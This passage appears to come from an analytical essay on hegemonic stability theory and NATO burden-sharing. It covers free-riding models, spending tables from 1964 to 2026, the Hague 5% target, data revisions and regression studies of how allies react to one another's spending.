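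The reasons are not equally strong. Gilpin himself weakens the one about weapons by granting that modern war had been taking a smaller share of national income than in the past, and that Britain and the United States had paid less for their positions, relative to their means, than earlier dominant powers had.

For consumption, he relies on the historian Carlo Cipolla, who found that public spending rose sharply in mature empires. Cipolla cites, for example, the yield of two Spanish taxes, which rose more than fivefold between 1504 and 1596. Prices more than tripled over the same years, so the yield probably less than doubled in real terms in almost a century, and the figure doesn't show how fast the Spanish economy was growing.

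The spread of skills looks like the best of the reasons for expecting costs to rise. A follower can copy a proven technique without paying to develop it, and Gilpin thinks states can delay this but not prevent it. This reason would apply even to a dominant power with no allies.

### What free-riding adds

Gilpin joins the two halves of his argument in one step: protection becomes dearer, dominant powers overpay for it, and so in time the costs outrun the benefits. Overpaying doesn't make a cost rise, however. The dominant power's burden, as a share of its income, is

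burden = s × C ÷ Y

where C is the total cost of the order, s is the share of it that the dominant power pays, and Y is its income. The burden grows if C grows faster than Y, or if s goes up. Free-riding makes s large. It makes the burden *grow* only if the partners' share keeps shrinking.

Free-riding can still make the dominant power come under strain sooner. Suppose the whole order initially costs 5% of the dominant power's income, the cost grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 2%, and real strain begins once the dominant power itself pays 5% of its income. If it pays 90% of the cost, its burden starts at 4.5% and reaches 5% in about 11 years. If its partners pay half, its burden starts at 2.5% and takes about 71 years to reach 5%. The burden grows at the same rate in both cases because the cost grows faster than the economy, but free-riding makes the strain begin about 60 years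 earlier.

Free-riding may also have an indirect effect, because partners that save on defence can invest the money and grow faster while the protector invests less. Gilpin warns that an ally can profit from an alliance and later turn against the power that protected it, as the Goths did after learning Roman military methods.

Here his account fits poorly with the economic model of alliances. If partners grow richer and stay loyal, they should want more defence, and the largest member's share should fall. In the version of the two-country example where half of each country's benefit from its own forces is private, the large country bought 173 units and paid 73% of the total cost. If the small country catches up until it values defence as highly as the large one does, each buys 150 units, so the large country spends less and pays only half of the total.

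Growth among rivals, unlike growth among allies, raises the total cost of protection, so Gilpin's argument depends on which countries are catching up. Both allies and rivals were catching up after 1945. By Webb and Krasner's figures, the American economy was 17 times the size of Japan's in 1953 and less than three times its size in 1986. It was about three times the size of the Soviet economy in 1951 and less than twice its size in 1970. Japan's growth should have lowered the American share of the cost and Soviet growth should have raised the total, but the theory cannot predict which effect would be larger.

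### Other ways to pay for order

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes a benevolent strand of the theory, in which the hegemon provides for everyone, from a coercive one. The difference affects who exploits whom. Suppose that keeping the world economy stable costs 105 a year and is worth 200 to all countries together, divided in proportion to the size of their economies. A hegemon with 55% of the world economy gets 110 and pays the full 105, for a net gain of 5, while the other countries get 90 and pay nothing.

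But a state that strong may be able to make the others pay. If it charges them in proportion to what they gain, its own payment falls to about 58. If it takes the entire 90 they gain, it pays only 15 and comes out 95 ahead, while the small countries gain nothing. Gilpin's partial answer is that tribute provokes revolt, as Athens found when it raised its demands on its allies. Coercion may reduce the hegemon's burden for a while and then add the cost of suppressing rebellions.

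Snidal also attacked the assumption that only one state can provide stability. Suppose the hegemon in the example shrinks to 25% of the world economy and two other states are now the same size. Each of the three gains 50 from stability, which costs 105. None would pay that alone, and no two would pay it together, because their combined benefit is only 100. All three would pay it together, because each would contribute 35 and come out 15 ahead. None of them can free-ride, because the other two would then stop paying.

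The former hegemon now gains more from stability than it did at its height. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) objected to how Snidal had argued for this kind of result. But their own model supported his view that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, and it suggested that even the hegemon may benefit.

With the same numbers, nobody pays if each of the three expects the other two to do nothing, which was roughly Kindleberger's picture of 1929. He can therefore accept that a small group is able to replace a hegemon and still doubt that it will. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that a group of great powers did take over the American role in the mid-1970s. Webb and Krasner give the United States more of the credit, at least for handling the debt crisis of the early 1980s, when it kept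 its market open and provided emergency finance to the biggest debtors in the developing world.

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) argues that institutions set up under a hegemon can go on helping states reach the better outcome without it, because governments deal with one another repeatedly and the institutions let them see who is keeping their promises. If one of the three countries secretly skips its payment, and the others cover the gap for a year before they notice and give up, that country saves 35 and then loses 15 a year. By the third year of the breakdown, it is worse off than if it had paid. An institution that exposed the cheating sooner would reduce the gain from it.

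Events seemed to support Keohane. Gilpin, Krasner and Kindleberger had all expected American decline to bring instability and closed markets, but tariffs kept falling. Webb and Krasner found that world trade grew by 6% a year in the 1970s, while output grew by 4.3%, and that trade still grew faster than output in the 1980s.

This is a doubtful test because the United States may never have lost its hegemony. The American share of the industrial democracies' combined output fell from 58% in 1953 to 40% in 1970 and then stayed there. Susan Strange, a British scholar of the world economy, called lost American hegemony a "myth" in 1987, and Cohen relates that Keohane later conceded the point to her. DeLong, in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, thinks that the American ability to lead was rising when Keohane wrote and fell below its 1970s level only with the 2016 election.

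DeLong's essay is an angry one about Trump, and other writers would date the decline differently. If DeLong is even roughly right, Keohane's institutions have only recently begun to face the test Keohane had in mind. DeLong's account would also be a problem for Gilpin, because DeLong blames the decline on "self-inflicted wounds," while Gilpin expects unavoidable costs to wear a hegemon down.

### Private gains and closed doors

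Bruce Russett questioned whether the hegemon was overpaying. In *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony* (1985), he argued that the United States had taken much of the return on its leadership as private gain, in the form of prosperity, security and an international settlement to its liking. A country that pays most of the cost isn't exploited if it also gets most of the benefit. This argument weakens the claim about unequal burdens more than the claim about rising ones. Gilpin can accept that the gains were large in 1950 and argue that they have since shrunk, though that would have to be measured.

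Open trade is at least partly a club good. Webb and Krasner point out that the Tokyo Round trade agreements of the late 1970s included codes on non-tariff barriers, and that only countries that signed a code were entitled to its benefits.

The political scientist John Conybeare argued that a hegemon may have the strongest motive to restrict trade. A very large buyer can use a tariff to push down the price of what it imports, whereas a small country can't affect world prices, so its tariff mostly hurts its own consumers.

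Suppose a hegemon buys Q units of a foreign good when the price at home is 100 − Q, and foreigners supply Q units at a price of 40 + Q. Under free trade it imports 30 units at a price of 70, and each side gains 450. If the hegemon imposes a tariff of 20 and nobody retaliates, imports fall to 20 units, the price at home rises to 80, and foreign sellers receive 60 per unit. The gain to the hegemon's consumers drops to 200, but its treasury collects 400, so its total gain rises from 450 to 600. The foreigners' gain falls from 450 to 200, leaving the world as a whole 100 worse off.

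Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, responded to these criticisms by defending the theory's logic, though not its historical accuracy. Gowa argued that a far-sighted hegemon has reason not to extract all it can from its partners, much as a firm that dominates a market sometimes keeps its price low to keep out new competitors.

Gowa also looked at what it takes to exclude cheats. A country that closes its market to a cheat hurts its own importers, while every other member of the club benefits from the example. Each member may therefore wait for another to punish the cheat, which is free-riding on enforcement. The hegemon may well end up doing the punishing, which is a real cost, though a smaller one than supplying open markets to every country.

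### What two hegemons can show

The modern record contains two hegemons, Britain and the United States, with a gap between them. Krasner's six periods aren't six independent tests, since the same two countries led in all of them. American leadership also wasn't the only difference between the 1930s and the years after 1945. After the war, governments remembered the Depression, and most of the big trading nations were on the same side against the Soviet Union.

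Webb and Krasner think this last difference explains a good deal. States usually worry that a trading partner will grow stronger and become a threat, but allies could worry less. The United States opened its market to them even while they were catching up, and restricted trade with the Soviet bloc even though its exporters suffered. On this reading, the alliance produced much of what others credit to hegemony.

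Scholars disagree about when Britain was a hegemon, and about whether it ever was. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, mentions research that had begun to question British hegemony. DeLong dates it from 1870 and calls Britain merely predominant before that. By his dates, Britain and France signed their free-trade treaty of 1860 before British hegemony began, and most of Europe raised its tariffs again during it. Krasner treats Britain as rising until 1879, and so counts the same decades as evidence for the theory.

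With so few historical cases, it is easier to refute sweeping claims than to establish modest ones. For example, one clear case of stability without a hegemon is enough to show that a hegemon isn't necessary. Barry Eichengreen's *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* compared the birth, operation and collapse of three monetary systems: the gold standard before 1914, its interwar successor, and the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates after 1945. Cohen reports that the evidence was mixed, and that hegemony seemed neither necessary nor sufficient for stability.

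Researchers can also study change within a single case. Arab oil exporters tried an embargo after the Middle East war of 1967 and failed, then tried again in 1973 and succeeded. Webb and Krasner attribute the difference to the United States, which had enough spare oil production capacity to make up the shortfall in 1967 but had become an importer by 1973. The exporters and their tactic were largely the same both times. Other things had also changed in those six years, but this is still better evidence that a hegemon's resources matter than any comparison of the 1930s with the 1950s.

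Gilpin's claim about rising costs is harder to test than the claim about stability because it sets no time limit, so a great power could survive another century without refuting it. The Byzantine Empire lasted a thousand years, and he counts several hundred of them as decline. He also allows that societies can renew themselves, as Britain did several times.

His two modern cases, Britain and the United States, differ greatly in cost. He quotes an estimate by Harold and Margaret Sprout that Britain in the 1860s spent, after inflation, 1% to 2% of what the United States was spending on its military around 1960, for at least as much influence. Comparing two hegemons can't show whether costs rise over a single hegemon's lifetime. Testing that requires tracking one power's spending relative to its own income, year by year, along with its allies' payments.

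## Who pays in NATO, from 1949 to 2026

NATO has kept better records for such a test than any earlier great power left. It publishes figures for its members' military spending from 1949 onward, and since 1963 it has applied the same definition to every member. Earlier figures are less comparable, and even now NATO's totals can differ a good deal from those governments announce at home.

### What NATO counts

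NATO (2026) counts as defence spending what a national government pays for its own armed forces, for those of other allies, or for the alliance as a whole. This includes pensions for retired soldiers and civilian staff, and research, even on weapons that never go into production. A government may include only those coast guard and police units that have military training and equipment, can serve under military command and could realistically deploy abroad. Civil defence and spending by regions and cities don't count. When one ally gives military aid to another, only the donor counts it. Aid to a partner outside the alliance counts if it goes through a trust fund that all the allies have approved, but direct military aid does not.

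Nearly all of this money stays under national control. NATO also has common funds, which pay for its command structure and for joint operations and equipment. *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts them at about €4.6 billion ($5.2 billion) in 2025, roughly 0.3% of members' total defence spending. The United States has about half of the alliance's output but pays only 14.9% of the common funds, under a formula based on national income.

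In June, Hegseth threatened to make America's "annual NATO dues" depend on what the allies spend. He may have meant the American contribution to NATO's common budgets, which is less than $0.8 billion, or under a tenth of 1% of the American military budget. No ally owes the larger sums in dispute to NATO or to any other member, so they are not dues.

### Why people dispute the measure

NATO counts what each member spends on its own forces wherever they serve, so an American aircraft carrier in the Pacific counts in full. The American budget is difficult to divide by region, because a bomber based in Missouri could fly to Europe or to Asia, but the effect of any given split is easy to calculate. According to NATO's *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2025* (2026), the United States spent 3.19% of its output on defence in 2025, and the other allies together spent 2.33% of their combined output.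 In 2014 the figures were 3.71% and 1.40%. If half of the American budget served other regions in both years, the remaining half was a heavier burden than the allies' spending in 2014 (1.86% against 1.40%) but a lighter one in 2025 (1.60% against 2.33%). This comparison slightly overstates the allies' share of the burden, because some of their spending has nothing to do with NATO either.

Exchange rates cause a different problem. NATO converts every currency into dollars at the year's average rate, so a stronger dollar can make the other allies appear to spend less. The European and Canadian total fell by 1% between 2021 and 2022 in current dollars, but it rose by 4% in constant 2021 prices and exchange rates. In Turkey, an extreme case, spending from 2014 to 2022 fell by 10% in current dollars but rose by 37% in constant ones. Turkey's defence burden still fell from 1.44% to 1.33% of GDP,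 because its economy grew faster than its military budget.

The two totals for the allies' increase in 2025 also differ only because NATO gives one in 2021 prices ($90 billion) and the other in nominal terms ($139 billion).

The defence burden is a country's military spending as a share of its output, so it needs no currency conversion. But it can change because the output figure changes. Luxembourg's burden rose from 0.57% in 2022 to 1.00% in 2023, although its spending rose by only 19%, because NATO's figure for its output fell by almost a third. That fall looks more like a change in how output was measured than a recession.

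These figures don't measure military strength. Bulgaria's burden rose from 1.45% in 2018 to 3.15% in 2019, then fell to 1.59% in 2020. Its army can't have doubled in strength and then halved in two years, so a large purchase probably caused the spike.

How a country divides its budget matters too, because salaries and pensions count as defence spending just as missiles do. CSIS calculates that the average member spent 13% of its defence budget on equipment in 2014 and nearly 32% in 2025, while the share for personnel fell from almost 60% to 35%. ICDS expects Norway, which spends more than 3% of GDP on defence, to be the only ally that misses NATO's 20% guideline for equipment in 2026. Albania, which barely reaches 2% of GDP, is expected to spend half its defence budget on equipment. The equipment share doesn't show whether a country has trained its crews or bought enough ammunition.

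### The test on 1964 data

Olson and Zeckhauser also had to rely on the defence burden. They predicted that bigger economies would tend to carry heavier burdens and tested this on 1964 figures from the Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Their sample included all 15 NATO members at the time except Iceland, which has no armed forces.

They ranked the members by output and again by burden, then compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It is calculated from the sum of the squared differences between each country's two ranks.

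| Country | Output, 1964 ($ billion) | Rank by output | Defence burden | Rank by burden | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.03 | 1 | 9.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Germany | 88.87 | 2 | 5.5% | 6 | 16 |
| United Kingdom | 79.46 | 3 | 7.0% | 3 | 0 |
| France | 73.40 | 4 | 6.7% | 4 | 0 |
| Italy | 43.63 | 5 | 4.1% | 10 | 25 |
| Canada | 38.14 | 6 | 4.4% | 8 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 15.00 | 7 | 4.9% | 7 | 0 |
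| Belgium | 13.43 | 8 | 3.7% | 12 | 16 |
| Denmark | 7.73 | 9 | 3.3% | 13 | 16 |
| Turkey | 6.69 | 10 | 5.8% | 5 | 25 |
| Norway | 5.64 | 11 | 3.9% | 11 | 0 |
| Greece | 4.31 | 12 | 4.2% | 9 | 9 |
| Portugal | 2.88 | 13 | 7.7% | 2 | 121 |
| Luxembourg | 0.53 | 14 | 1.7% | 14 | 0 |

The squares sum to 232. With n countries, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) ÷ n(n² − 1) = 1 − 1,392 ÷ 2,730 = 0.49

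If size and burden were unrelated, a correlation this high would occur less than one time in 20. The correlation is only just above the threshold for 14 countries, which is about 0.46.

Olson and Zeckhauser found that bigger economies carried heavier burdens even after accounting for income per person. They checked this because people in bigger economies might simply be richer and able to spare the money. Countries' rankings by burden and by income per person are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.13. Denmark and Luxembourg were rich and spent little, while Portugal and Turkey were poor and spent a lot.

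The sample is small enough that one or two countries can change the answer. More than half of the 232 comes from Portugal, which was thirteenth by output and second by burden because of its colonial wars in Africa. Repeating the calculation without certain countries gives quite different results:

| Countries left out | Countries remaining | Sum of squares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 232 | 0.49 |
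| Portugal | 13 | 100 | 0.73 |
| United States | 13 | 232 | 0.36 |
| United States and Luxembourg | 12 | 232 | 0.19 |
| Portugal and United States | 12 | 100 | 0.65 |

Leaving out the United States, which is first in both rankings, moves every other country up one place in each, so the differences between each country's two ranks don't change. The squared differences still add up to 232, but with 13 countries instead of 14 that gives a rank correlation of only 0.36, which is below the threshold for significance. Luxembourg, last in both rankings, supports the correlation as much as the United States does. Without both countries, little of the correlation remains.

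If Portugal is also excluded, however, the pattern is strong with or without the United States. The strength of the 1964 evidence therefore depends mostly on whether it is fair to exclude Portugal. The argument for excluding it is that its troops fighting in Angola mainly served a Portuguese purpose. But the same question arises for British garrisons in Asia and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey, which also pushed spending above what those countries' size would suggest. Excluding only Portugal, the country that fits the theory worst, makes the theory look better than it is.

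### The same test in 2014 and 2025

The test can be repeated for later years using the country tables in NATO's annual report. The correlations given here are new calculations from those tables, with output in 2021 prices, and NATO has not published them. For the 27 members that had armed forces in 2014, the correlation is 0.23, too weak to rule out chance. For the 31 in 2025, it is 0.00. Among the fourteen countries in the original test, it is −0.01.

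In July 2026 NATO revised some of its burden figures for 2025. With the new figures for Germany, Portugal, Czechia, Slovenia and Albania, the correlation for all 31 members rises only to about 0.05.

The main reason for the change since 1964 is that several small economies near Russia now have some of the heaviest burdens. Leaving out Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, much as one might leave out Portugal in 1964, raises the 2025 figure to about 0.2, which is still weak. Some larger economies are near the bottom of the ranking. Canada, Italy and Spain ranked fifth to seventh in output, in some order, and the annual report put each at 2.00% or 2.01% of GDP.

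The ranking is also less informative than it was in 1964. Ten allies had burdens between 2.00% and 2.05%, so a few hundredths of a percentage point could move a country several places. Those allies probably stopped there because NATO had set a 2% target.

The correlation tests whether burdens rise with size across the whole alliance, and it gives Estonia the same weight as the United States, whose economy is about 730 times larger. A correlation of zero therefore doesn't mean that members share the cost equally. The largest member can still pay more than its share while burdens are unrelated to size among the other thirty, and this was roughly the case in 2025.

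### The American share since 1964

Comparing the United States' share of NATO's military spending with its share of NATO's economic output addresses the complaint about free-riding more directly. The 1964 figures are totals calculated from Olson and Zeckhauser's table, and the later ones are from NATO's annual report and ICDS, in 2021 prices.

| Year | American burden | Other allies' combined burden | American share of output | American share of military spending |
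|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 9.0% | 5.6% | 60% | 71% |
| 2014 | 3.71% | 1.40% | 50% | 73% |
| 2021 | 3.47% | 1.62% | 52% | 70% |
| 2025 | 3.19% | 2.33% | 52% | 59% |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 3.2% | 2.53% | about 51% | 57% |

In each of these years, the United States' share of NATO defense spending exceeded its share of the members' combined output. The gap was 11 percentage points in 1964, 23 in 2014 and 8 in 2025. If every member had spent the same percentage of its output on defense, and the alliance's total spending had not changed, the United States would have spent $232 billion less in 2014 and about $111 billion less in 2025.

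Much of the complaint about free-riding describes the NATO of 2014 better than that of 2026. In 2014 the American burden was more than two and a half times that of the other allies. The imbalance was much smaller in 1964, when the other allies also carried a heavy burden. By 2025 the American burden was 1.4 times that of the other allies. The share paid by Europe and Canada rose from 30.3% in 2021 to 40.7% in 2025, and ICDS reports a forecast of 42.7% for 2026.

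Enlargement accounts for a little of the rise in European and Canadian spending. NATO says that this spending rose by 106% in real terms between 2014 and 2025, but the 2025 total includes Finland, Sweden, Montenegro and North Macedonia, which were not members in 2014. Without them the rise is about 97%.

The defence publisher Janes's own count puts the share of the allies other than the United States at 32% in 2022, 35% in 2025 and 41% in 2026. Its 2026 figure is close to NATO's, but it shows most of the recent increase happening a year later than NATO's figures do. This difference in timing affects whether the increase can be credited to a particular summit or speech.

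ICDS suggests that Europe and Canada could spend more than the United States by the end of the decade if current trends continue. But the trend may already be slowing. The allies' share rose by more than four percentage points from 2024 to 2025, but is forecast to rise by only about two from 2025 to 2026.

These figures do not support the claim that a dominant power's costs keep rising until they weaken it. The American burden fell by almost two-thirds between 1964 and 2025, and for at least half a century of that decline the United States paid about 70% or more of the bill in the years covered here. However, figures for a few separate years cannot show the peaks between them, and a burden that falls because a rival has collapsed could rise again when a new one appears.

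### The targets

NATO's defence ministers first agreed on a guideline of spending 2% of GDP on defence in 2006. At a summit in Wales in 2014, after Russia had annexed Crimea, the heads of government promised to aim for it within a decade. Only 3 of the 27 members with armed forces spent that much in 2014, and 7 of 29 did in 2022. In 2023, the leaders redefined 2% as a minimum.

At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO members set a much higher target of 5% of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5% must go to "core" defence, the spending NATO's definition has always covered. Up to 1.5% can go to related spending, such as protecting networks and infrastructure, preparing civilians for emergencies and supporting the arms industry. Members must submit annual plans for the core part, and NATO will review the whole scheme in 2029. The National reports that Spain, which obtained an exemption, has ruled out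 going above 2.1%.

The core target separates members much more than the old one did. ICDS lists five members that NATO expects to exceed 3.5% in 2026. The three Baltic states lead, with 5.33% in Lithuania, 5.11% in Estonia and 4.92% in Latvia. Poland follows at 4.68%, and Greece is just over the line at 3.65%. Together the five produce only about 2% of the alliance's output. The United States, Denmark, Norway and Sweden come next, all above 3%, while ten allies are only slightly above 2%.

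The other part of the target is easier to reach. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicts that 17 members will meet the 1.5% guideline in 2026, nine years early. Rutte told reporters in July that Europe and Canada were already investing about 4% of their output in defence and security, according to The Sofia Globe's *Nato chief* (2026). Their core spending is 2.53%, so nearly 1.5 percentage points of Rutte's figure must come from the wider category. Governments would probably have spent some of that on roads, ports and computer networks anyway. Rutte's 4% is not comparable with the American 3.2%, which covers core defence only.

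### How three allies dropped below 2%

In August 2025 NATO projected that every ally with armed forces would reach the old target of 2% of GDP that year. Euronews (2025) named eleven that would only just reach it for the first time, including Albania and Slovenia. NATO's annual report, published in March 2026, stated that all of them had met it. Slovenia spent 2.04%, Czechia 2.01% and Albania 2.00%.

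By June, NATO sources were telling reporters that Czechia, Slovenia and Albania had spent less than agreed after all, according to Nieuws.nl's *Minstens drie NAVO-landen staken toch te weinig in defensie* (2026). The National wrote that NATO had reportedly asked the three to resubmit parts of their data. The tables of 7 July put Czechia at 1.86%, Slovenia at 1.57% and Albania at 1.48%, so 28 of the 31 had reached the target.

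According to ICDS, the July revision used official data on what governments had spent, while the earlier figures relied on their plans. The annual report labels its 2025 figures as estimates, and its foreword says more cautiously that all allies had "reported" spending of at least 2%. The March statement was therefore premature and is now out of date.

Other countries' figures also changed, but attracted less attention because they did not cross the line. Estonia's rose past 3.5%. Germany's fell from 2.39% to 2.22%, a revision worth roughly $8 billion, about as much as Czechia's entire defence budget. *124.7 billion euros* (2026), an article on Germany's report to NATO, gives the lower figure. The European and Canadian total fell only slightly, from $574 billion to $571 billion in 2021 prices. Small revisions can easily change the number of allies above a threshold, especially when so many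 aim to land just above it, but the alliance's totals are much more stable.

The figures for 2026 are still forecasts, so the same thing could happen again. Novinky's *Pět členů NATO dá letos na obranu podle odhadů přes 3,5 procenta* (2026) gives 2.01% for Czechia, the same figure NATO's March report gave for 2025. ICDS warns that Czechia could end up below 2%. NATO expects only Slovenia, at 1.61%, to miss the old target. According to Primorske novice's *Slovenija letos po ocenah Nata edina članica z obrambnimi izdatki pod dvema* (2026), a note in NATO's tables explains that this figure reflects the position when a new government took office in early June, and that the government has committed itself to the Hague targets.

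### Similar burdens, different reasons

A shortfall like Slovenia's may arise because the government is content to let its allies pay, a supplier delivered late, or parliament held up the budget. NATO's tables would show the same 1.57% in each case.

High figures are also hard to interpret. In the March tables, Finland's burden for 2025 was 2.87% and Greece's was 2.79%. Finland has a long border with Russia, while some of Greece's spending is for protection against Turkey, an ally with which it has a long-running dispute. A euro spent by either government adds the same amount to NATO's total.

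Whether any of these countries is free-riding depends on how it adjusts its budget when others change theirs, which a single year's ranking can't show.

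## How allies react to each other, to threats and to American pressure

A low military budget proves little about free-riding by itself. Plümper and Neumayer (2015) show why in *Free-riding in alliances* by comparing Denmark with the United States. Denmark has NATO members for neighbours and few military interests beyond northern Europe and the North Atlantic. The United States has troops in about 150 countries and owns roughly 80% of the world's aircraft carriers. Olson and Zeckhauser's correlation between country size and defence burden could therefore appear among countries with no alliance, as long as the bigger ones had wider interests.

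To find out whether an ally spends less *because* others spend more, researchers have to allow for everything else that changed at the same time.

### What a spatial regression measures

A regression estimates how much one quantity changes with another when the remaining influences stay fixed. In a *spatial* regression, one of the influences on each country is what other countries do, and the researcher decides how much weight each of them gets. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, applied the method to 27 NATO members, with data from 1975 to 2021. In simplified form, their equation is

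own spending = ρ × (weighted total of allies' spending) + φ × (own spending last year) + other influences

The other influences include national output, population, a curved time trend and a fixed level for each country, which accounts for anything that never changes, such as a long border with Russia. Spending is in logarithms, so the results can be read as percentages. A negative ρ means that a country's budget falls as its allies' budgets rise, the pattern expected from free-riding. A positive ρ would suggest that allies copy one another or arm against each other.

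The weights fall as the distance between capitals grows. Vilnius is about 260 km from Riga and 3,100 km from Lisbon, so for Lithuania a 1% change in Latvia's budget counts about twelve times as much as a 1% change in Portugal's. The idea is that a neighbour's army is more likely to arrive in time.

The method handles two problems that an ordinary regression would miss. Latvia may react to Lithuania while Lithuania reacts to Latvia, so the researchers estimate all the reactions together. Neighbours also experience the same shocks, such as a regional scare, which move their budgets together even though neither is reacting to the other. The full model includes a separate term for these shocks.

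### How strongly allies react

Several studies of this type find free-riding. George and Sandler (2018), in *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, found it in all three periods they examined, which began in 1968, 1991 and 1999. They also found that location made no difference before 1975, which fits the joint-product model, in which allies share nuclear deterrence more fully than conventional forces. But the date is a little awkward because NATO adopted flexible response in 1967, and a researcher who can choose either year as the turning point has some room to find the one that fits.

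European governments sometimes reply that they contribute to security by other means. Kim and Sandler (2024), in *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020*, tested this by adding foreign aid and payments for UN peacekeeping to military spending. Allies still reduced the combined total when others raised theirs. George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, found that free-riding was strongest in equipment spending, followed by operations and maintenance, then personnel. This is plausible because a government can postpone buying tanks more easily than it can dismiss soldiers.

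A negative ρ shows the direction of a country's reaction to its allies' spending, but finding the size takes further calculation. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis calculate that if all of a country's allies raise their military spending by 1%, that country lowers its own by about 0.016% in the same year. If the allies' increase is permanent, the reduction grows to between 0.21% and 0.31% over 15 years, depending on the period studied.

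The effect grows because governments start from last year's budget. A cut of 0.016% mostly carries over into the next year, when the government cuts a little more for the same reason, and fifteen cuts of 0.016% come to 0.24%. Earlier studies left out this carry-over, so they exaggerated the immediate effect and missed most of the later effect. When Kuokštytė and Kuokštis left it out too, their estimate of the immediate effect almost tripled, to 0.046%, and their model included no later effect.

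The reaction is small in dollar terms. Davidson (2023), in *No ‘free-riding’ here*, puts Lithuania's 2022 defence budget at $1.5 billion. If Lithuania reacted like the average ally, a 1% rise in defence spending across the rest of NATO (about $11 billion at the time) would lower its budget by $240,000 in the first year. After 15 years, its budget would be about $3 million to $5 million a year lower than otherwise. That long-run cut is three or four hundredths of a cent for each extra dollar the allies spend, compared with 90 cents in the earlier example from Olson and Zeckhauser's model.

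The proportional effect is easier to take seriously. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis conclude that free-riding is more substantial than earlier work implied, and that some of the concern about it may have been justified. If all the other allies doubled their spending, a change far larger than those in the data, their estimate implies that the average member would be spending 14% to 19% less after 15 years than it otherwise would. An ally with a defence burden of 1.4% would have had one of 1.6% or 1.7% without the doubling. That is a real difference, but free-riding on this scale could explain only a small part of the gap in 2014, when the American burden was 3.7% and the other allies averaged 1.4%.

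Washington is about 7,300 km from Vilnius, so American spending gets very little weight in the estimate, and the main result describes how allies react to their neighbours. The main findings held when Kuokštytė and Kuokštis dropped the United States altogether, and when they treated it as every ally's nearest neighbour. The findings also held when they added Russian military spending, nearness to Russia and, as a rough measure of American pressure, host-nation support (what a country gives towards the cost of foreign troops on its soil).

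Unmeasured threats can still bias the result in either direction. A threat that alarms every member pushes all budgets up together, which would hide free-riding, while one that alarms only some members can look like free-riding. If Poland arms because it fears Russia while Portugal cuts its budget to reduce its debt, the Portuguese cut may show up in the regression as a reaction to the Polish increase. The smooth time trend cannot account for a sudden event like the annexation of Crimea, and the data stop before the invasion of 2022.

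The estimated reaction was broadly similar for periods beginning in 1975, 1991 and 1999. This is the most useful result for assessing the claim that a dominant power's burden grows. If free-riding had steadily worsened as NATO took in more members, the reaction should have been stronger in the later periods.

### Twelve allies and two superpowers

Plümper and Neumayer studied 12 allies of the United States from 1956 to 1988 and asked how fast each one's military spending grew when American or Soviet spending grew. Using growth rates removes most of the difference between a superpower and a small country like Denmark, because worldwide interests require a large budget but not one that grows faster every year.

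They counted Soviet growth only in years when it was higher than American growth. An ally could help by keeping pace with the United States, or by responding when the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. If the two responses added up to 1 or more, they judged that the ally was not free-riding. The table gives the estimated responses to each extra percentage point of growth, with totals calculated from unrounded figures.

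| Ally | Response to American growth | Response to faster Soviet growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Greece | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Netherlands | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Canada | 0.12 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| Belgium | −0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
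| Turkey | −0.40 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| France | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Britain | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

Only Portugal, which was fighting colonial wars, passed the test. For West Germany the answer depended on the version of the model.

Under this demanding definition, a government that ignored both superpowers and kept its budget on a steady course would score 0 and count as a free-rider, even though it had never cut anything in response to American spending. The economic model predicts cuts, which would show up in the first column of figures. Only the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Turkey reliably slowed their own spending when American spending sped up. When Plümper and Neumayer left out the main years of the Vietnam War, during which much of the American increase had nothing to do with Europe, those four reacted more strongly and Denmark joined them. But in that analysis Italy and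 Norway raised their spending along with the United States. So the evidence for the reaction Olson and Zeckhauser described is fairly good for some allies and absent for others.

The totals have almost no relation to the size of a country's economy, with a correlation of 0.10, or −0.12 without Portugal. Twelve countries are too few to settle the matter, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. Still, two of the largest economies, Britain and France, are at the bottom of the table, where the exploitation hypothesis predicts the smallest would be.

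This may be partly because Britain and France were giving up their empires during these years and needed fewer soldiers overseas. Plümper and Neumayer partly allowed for this by giving each country its own trend, which raised the totals to about −0.20 for Britain and −0.09 for France. Lower spending on distant garrisons can look like free-riding in Europe, even in a study designed to tell the two apart.

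Geography explained free-riding better than size did. With Portugal excluded, allies free-rode less if they bordered a member of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact or lay within 150 miles of one by sea, with a correlation of −0.72. Turkey was an exception, since it bordered the Soviet Union itself and still scored below zero. Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023), in *Free riding in NATO after the Rise of Russia*, found a similar pattern for 2009 to 2019, using defence burdens instead of growth rates. Members with exposed borders spent more, but the size of a member's economy did not explain its burden.

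Growth rates can hide free-riding by an ally that started from a very low level. An ally that left nearly everything to the United States in 1956 and then matched American growth every year would have scored 1.

### What Crimea changed

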